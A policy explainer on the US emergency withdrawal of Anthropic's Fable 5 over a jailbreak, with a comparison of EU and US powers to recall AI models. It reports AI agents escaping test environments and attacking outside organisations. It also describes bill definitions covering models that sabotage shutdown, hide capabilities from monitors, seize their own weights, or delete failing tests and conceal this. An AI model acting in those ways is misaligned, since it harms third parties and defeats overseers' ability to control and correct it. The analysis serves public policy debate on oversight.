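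Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk is still in dispute. A federal judge ruled against it in August, but Anthropic was still fighting a second designation, made under a different law, in an appeals court (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 3 September a Pentagon official said Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

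### What brought the models back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without a deal. The first concession came on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, and to approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove reported that the list of approved organisations had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

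Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That was sensible, because Anthropic knew who was using it, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. By then the company had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

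A 99% block rate offers limited protection if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore also has to detect repeated attempts, which is one reason it keeps the traffic for 30 days. A successful attempt matters little if the technique yields only what weaker models already provide, but it would matter for a serious jailbreak.

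The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more, but attacks are so rare that even a small increase can affect many users for each attack stopped. If one session in 100,000 used the technique and the classifier wrongly interrupted an extra 1% of harmless sessions, it would interrupt about 1,000 more harmless sessions for every attack it stopped. Each mistake is a fairly small inconvenience, since Opus 4.8 still answers.

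According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why they justified an emergency order.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, and Anthropic announced no new way of checking where they came from, so the remedy had nothing to do with nationality. Commerce seems to have used export law mainly to get a safety fix, because export law let it act immediately. Commerce published no conditions for the model's return, although the four House members had asked on 18 June what those conditions were and who would decide. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce.

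Alongside the fix, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks promptly, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Earlier access would probably not have prevented this episode. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also given officials the release date several times and that they had not objected. The trouble began two days after release, when an outside company found something and there was no agreement on how serious a finding had to be to take the model offline.

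### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic is now drafting such an agreement with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The last column gives a rough guess at how Amazon's finding would score, using Anthropic's description of it.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives users much more than existing tools do | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
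| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two, with little skill | Possibly high, since Anthropic called it relatively simple |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Low at first, though others might have found it independently |

Officials would have scored the first two much higher, because they believed the jailbreak opened up all of Mythos's cyber abilities. With the scale, both sides would have known to start by giving the same task to other public models and comparing the results, though the scale would not have settled their argument.

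Anthropic has not explained how to combine the four scores in its proposal, or what score should lead a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks. Like the FDA's recall classes, the scale rates a hazard without settling whether to stop using the product. But the FDA has its own scientists do the rating. If developers rate jailbreaks of their own models, they will be tempted to score them low.

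### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have this kind of power. In an essay on AI policy, he proposed that qualified outside testers examine the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If they found unacceptable risks, he wrote, the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" (Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*). He compared this with stopping unsafe aircraft from taking off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’ AI systems* (2026).

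Anthropic repeated the point when it complied with the order, and objected only to how the government had used its power. Amodei wanted outside testers to assess a model before the government blocked it, and he wanted protection against political favouritism. Lutnick acted on a report from one of Anthropic's investors and gave the order in a private letter without details. The government was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's designation. In these circumstances, even an official with a sound technical case would have struggled to convince people that the decision was impartial.

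Amodei's process would still need an emergency provision, because outside testing can take weeks and officials believed they had hours. A law could let the government suspend a model before outside testing, as long as it gave the developer its evidence in writing and had outside testers check that evidence within a few days. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX in March 2019 also took effect immediately, but the agency published it with its reasons. Under such a law, Anthropic could have shown its comparison with other models to an independent tester by mid-June, and Fable 5 might have returned two weeks earlier.

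## Laws and bills on ordering an AI model withdrawn

The Commerce Department used an export rule to take Claude Fable 5 offline because the United States had no law written for withdrawing a dangerous AI model. The European Union has such a law, the AI Act, which has given the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. In July, members of the US House of Representatives proposed two bills that would create a similar power, but neither appears to have become law by early December.

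### Withdrawal and recall in the EU AI Act

The AI Act takes much of its vocabulary from product safety law. *Article 3*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, defines a withdrawal as any measure meant to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines a recall as any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once customers have it.

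Under these definitions, switching off a model that people already use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, looks more like a recall, although in everyday terms it is a withdrawal. A withdrawal under the Act might only close the model to new customers. Both definitions cover AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. The Act also uses the two words for the models inside those systems but doesn't define them separately for models, so companies have some room to argue about what they must do.

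The Act treats AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices as high-risk. Under the rule reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell its customers, even if nobody has been hurt. If the system also endangers people, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83*, national authorities can also eventually have a high-risk system withdrawn because its paperwork is missing.

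The European Union's duties on high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late. They will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. "Request" is weaker than "order", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027,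 according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

Before it requests a withdrawal, the Commission can take several steps:

1. It can evaluate the model with the help of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedure, in force since 10 August 2026, including how providers must give access to the model.
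2. Its AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.
3. If the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, the provider can offer safety commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

The Commission does not have to take all these steps. Oddly, Article 93 sets a stricter condition for requesting safeguards than for requesting a withdrawal. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general principle of proportionality should still lead the Commission to try safeguards first. If it did not, a court would probably ask why.

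A recital of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Unless the matter is too urgent, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, compared with the 90 minutes that Anthropic's side says it had.

The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers over systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, demand access to the system, order corrections, and have the system withdrawn or recalled. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it formally finds a breach, and it must warn a country's national authority before it takes a system off that country's market. It can penalize a company that disobeys by up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

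The AI Office can inspect premises and demand access before it has found any breach. But before it can order the company to change the system, it generally has to find that the system breaks a rule, and most of the strict rules are those for high-risk systems, which have been postponed. One exception, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against this. The AI Office may therefore find it easier to act against a chatbot with poor image safeguards than against one that helps hackers.

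### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon test its powers over models. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked the companies for information and was assessing their replies.

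The main legal dispute concerns research, because the Act does not cover testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagreed in October about whether the Act applied to these incidents at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

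The Commission has a reasonable argument if one of the models involved was already on sale in the EU. According to Lieu's office, OpenAI's breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had begun supplying GPT-5.6 to selected customers in late June. A provider's duty to manage the risks of a released model could plausibly extend to its own experiments with that model. The argument is much weaker for a model that had never been released. The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to attack outside companies.

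Even if the Commission wins this argument, a withdrawal would be a poor remedy because it would cut off European customers without making anyone's test environment more secure. Binding commitments on how the companies isolate their tests would deal with the problem directly and cause users almost no disruption.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach became public (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, order a model shut down.

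The bill applies to a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also have been worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A cloud company that serves another developer's model, as Amazon did with Fable 5, could be covered. A company that only publishes a model's weights probably would not be, and it could not shut down downloaded copies anyway. A new developer with a dangerous model and few customers would not be covered either, although CISA must review the definitions every year.

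Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the whole system down. Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
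- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario" and gives examples such as disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

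The bill excludes anything that happens in red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, or in other structured testing.

The thresholds for a covered incident are uneven. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and hides this from its monitor has arguably caused one, though the harm is trivial, while a model that helps a criminal build a weapon might not cause one until ten people have died. The Secretary can act only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so a strong warning sign would not be enough. Under the same standard, aviation regulators could not have grounded the 737 MAX on a suspicion that its two crashes were related.

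Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The government verifies compliance through an audit or inspection and reports the incident to Congress. Users hear about the order only after the Secretary has issued it, and the bill provides no transition period.

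A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the petition is pending. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition is considered refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. A business that depends on the model cannot petition. The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to state the conditions under which the model could return.

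### Where the bill's graduated measures come from

Under the bill, CISA must consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with measures that match the severity and urgency of a risk. The phrase almost certainly comes from *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, which proposes very similar measures.

| Measure in the 2023 paper | Nearest measure in the bill |
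|---|---|
| Block particular users | Suspend an account or user |
| Limit how often anyone may call the model | Slow the model down, or limit access or computing power |
| Remove features | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Forbid certain applications | Suspend a "use pattern" |
| Shut the model down | Suspend it or shut it down |
| Arrange fallbacks with customers in advance | Move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version |

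The narrower measures can often remove most of the danger while letting most use continue. Shutdown is right when the developer cannot tell which uses are dangerous, or when attackers keep evading the narrower limits.

O'Brien and colleagues advised developers, who can watch their own traffic and reverse a mistake within hours. They described a cycle of preparing, monitoring, acting and recovering. The bill covers the first three stages in some form but provides almost nothing for recovery.

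The bill's protection for dependent users is also weaker when the Secretary issues an emergency order. CISA has to consider the graduated measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the clause on emergency orders repeats neither duty. That clause ties the order to the incident, which concerns *h*, the harm from leaving the model in use, and does not mention *d*, the disruption from removing it. The Secretary could therefore shut off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on without having to consider the effect on them. Under the FDA's recall power, by contrast, the agency must leave a device in hospitals if removing it would be the greater health risk. Congress could fix the bill by repeating the infrastructure duty in the clause on emergency orders.

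### Whether the bill would have covered Fable 5

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, says Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Fable 5. It presents the bill as an answer to both that case and the Hugging Face breach, but the bill as worded may not cover either.

The Fable 5 order followed a report that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Nobody reported deaths, large losses or a refusal to shut down, and the model did what the researchers asked rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers bypassed the safeguards themselves, probably in structured testing, which weakens any argument an official could make that the model had altered its "safety restrictions" without authorisation, one of the bill's examples of lost control. The bill would therefore have given the Secretary no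 clear power to act. It also would not have stopped Commerce from using export law, because it leaves other powers untouched.

The Hugging Face breach is harder to decide. OpenAI described it as part of an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks, so the company could invoke the exception for structured testing. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. It would also have to show that attacking Hugging Face was an unintended goal, even though the evaluation had told the models to look for ways to attack. A court might well side with the government, but a law written in response to this incident should make the answer clear.

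If the Fable 5 order had fallen under the bill, Anthropic could have petitioned by the evening of 14 June and had an answer by 19 June, with silence counting as a refusal. Fable 5 returned 12 days after that date. However, the official who issued the order would also have decided the petition, so Anthropic might only have been refused sooner.

### The FRONTIER Act's suspension power

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,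 or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

Section 8 covers internal use, so it would apply even if the danger arose in a test. It also lets the Secretary act before anyone is hurt. Both features make it broader than Lieu's bill, but it requires a much greater danger.

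The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. After the order is issued, the developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information behind the order, and the government must show that adequate evidence supports it. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.

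To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings. Commerce must publish final orders, with some redactions. Every order, provisional or final, must list the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Anthropic had none of these protections in June.

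However, a court cannot review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks. Commerce could have kept it offline for twice as long without defending the decision before a judge. A short right of appeal after the first week would solve much of this problem without delaying the response to a real emergency.

Obernolte's bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, this clause could block some shutdowns under Lieu's bill. An official could still avoid the clause by citing ordinary national security concerns and going back to export law.

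The FRONTIER Act would also leave part of the Fable 5 dispute unresolved, because lawyers could argue from either of two clauses. Anthropic argued that other public models could do what the jailbreak unlocked. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But its exception for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", so the same answer from GPT-5.5 would not qualify.

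### Whether the fines are large enough

The two US bills set fines in dollars, while the EU sets most of its fines as a share of turnover. The table shows the maximum fines for a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day.

| Scheme | Maximum for disobeying | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 3% of annual turnover | $1.5 billion |
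| EU, system built on the company's own model | 5% of average daily turnover, each day | $6.8 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day | 15% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | $10 million a day | 7% of daily revenue |

Suppose the model brings in 40% of that revenue, or $55 million a day. Shutting it down would cost the company far more than even the $20 million fine, not counting revenue it keeps from customers who switch to another of its models. Lieu's bill also sets a maximum fine of $2 million a day for other breaches, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability. The company gets notice and a hearing before it has to pay either fine.

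The stronger threat comes from the courts. Under both bills the Attorney General can sue to enforce compliance, and the FRONTIER Act adds up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order. Few executives would risk prison to keep a model running. The EU's fine of $1.5 billion equals about 27 days of the model's revenue, so it becomes a weaker deterrent the longer a company expects to defy an order.

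### Objections to a withdrawal power

The most obvious danger is that a government could use the power to shut down a company that had criticised it or to favour a rival. The Fable 5 order came while the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts. Lieu's bill offers limited protection, because a political appointee makes the decision, hears the petition and need not publish the reasons. The FRONTIER Act offers more protection through published findings and expiry dates. Defenders of a new power can fairly reply that officials could already shut down a model with less procedure than either bill requires. This defence holds only if the new law closes off the old route, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

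A second objection is that companies may hesitate to build on a model that a government can switch off overnight, and foreign customers may turn to open-weight models instead. The bill's supporters expect the opposite. In a statement published by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compared shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive faster. He expects developers with reliable controls to win customers in higher-stakes markets. He may be right about the ability to stop a single misbehaving agent, which a bank or hospital would want, but he is less convincing about a government order that stops everyone's agents at once. Customers could plan for that risk if they knew in advance which fallback they would get, but neither bill guarantees them one.

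The government may also lack the skill to judge when a model is dangerous. CISA specializes in securing computer networks, and the government's main body for testing models, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Lieu's bill requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary but no technical test before an order. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if it has already published relevant methods, and Commerce can issue a provisional order without an assessment. The EU can bring in independent experts, and the Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office but does not specify how many staff it should have.

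A regulator's limited expertise strengthens the case for a quick outside check on any emergency order. It does not justify leaving the decision to developers alone, since they know the most but also have the most to lose from a shutdown. Such a regulator should also start with narrow, reversible measures where it can, because mistakenly limiting one feature does much less damage than mistakenly shutting down the whole model.

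### Licences, inspectors, reports and registers

The older regulators' leverage comes from continuing supervision, of which emergency orders are only a small part. The three AI schemes each include different parts of such a system.

| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | None for general-purpose models; some high-risk systems will need outside approval | None | Annual registration, without approval of the model |
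| Inspectors | The AI Office, with independent experts | Federal audits and inspections after an order | Licensed private verifiers, at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents | Covered incidents, within 15 days | Critical incidents, within 72 hours |
| Register of dependent users | None | None | None |

None of these laws and bills gives a regulator a power like the FAA's to certify aircraft, which Boeing needed the agency to do before its planes could fly. The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement comes closest, since a large developer could not operate a frontier model without a current filing. But the filing mainly lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not having one is $10,000 a day. A regulator could not refuse to register a company because its model was unsafe.

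The private verifiers would be more useful. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers must hire one to judge whether its safety measures are adequate, and the verifier must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the verifier may have the divided loyalty that weakened Boeing's in-house inspectors. To address this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and allows a verifier's licence to be revoked. It also lets Commerce order extra assessments.

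Incident reports will be useful only if companies send them promptly. Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report on a hosted model, when Anthropic could shut Fable 5 off in an evening. Companies may also be reluctant to look hard for incidents that could lead to a shutdown order. Both bills keep reports confidential, which should help somewhat, and the FRONTIER Act also lets the public report incidents.

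The missing register is the hardest gap to fill quickly. A developer knows which accounts use its model, but often not what they use it for. A hospital's scheduling software may run on a model the hospital has never heard of, through a supplier that the developer knows only as a paying account. The Secretary could not weigh the disruption to that hospital even if the law required it. A modest register would list organisations in critical sectors, what the model does for them, their fallback, and how many hours they can manage without the model. Baxter's customers had to supply similar information when they asked to keep their infusion pumps, but they had months to do it. An official ordering an emergency shutdown would need this information already on file.
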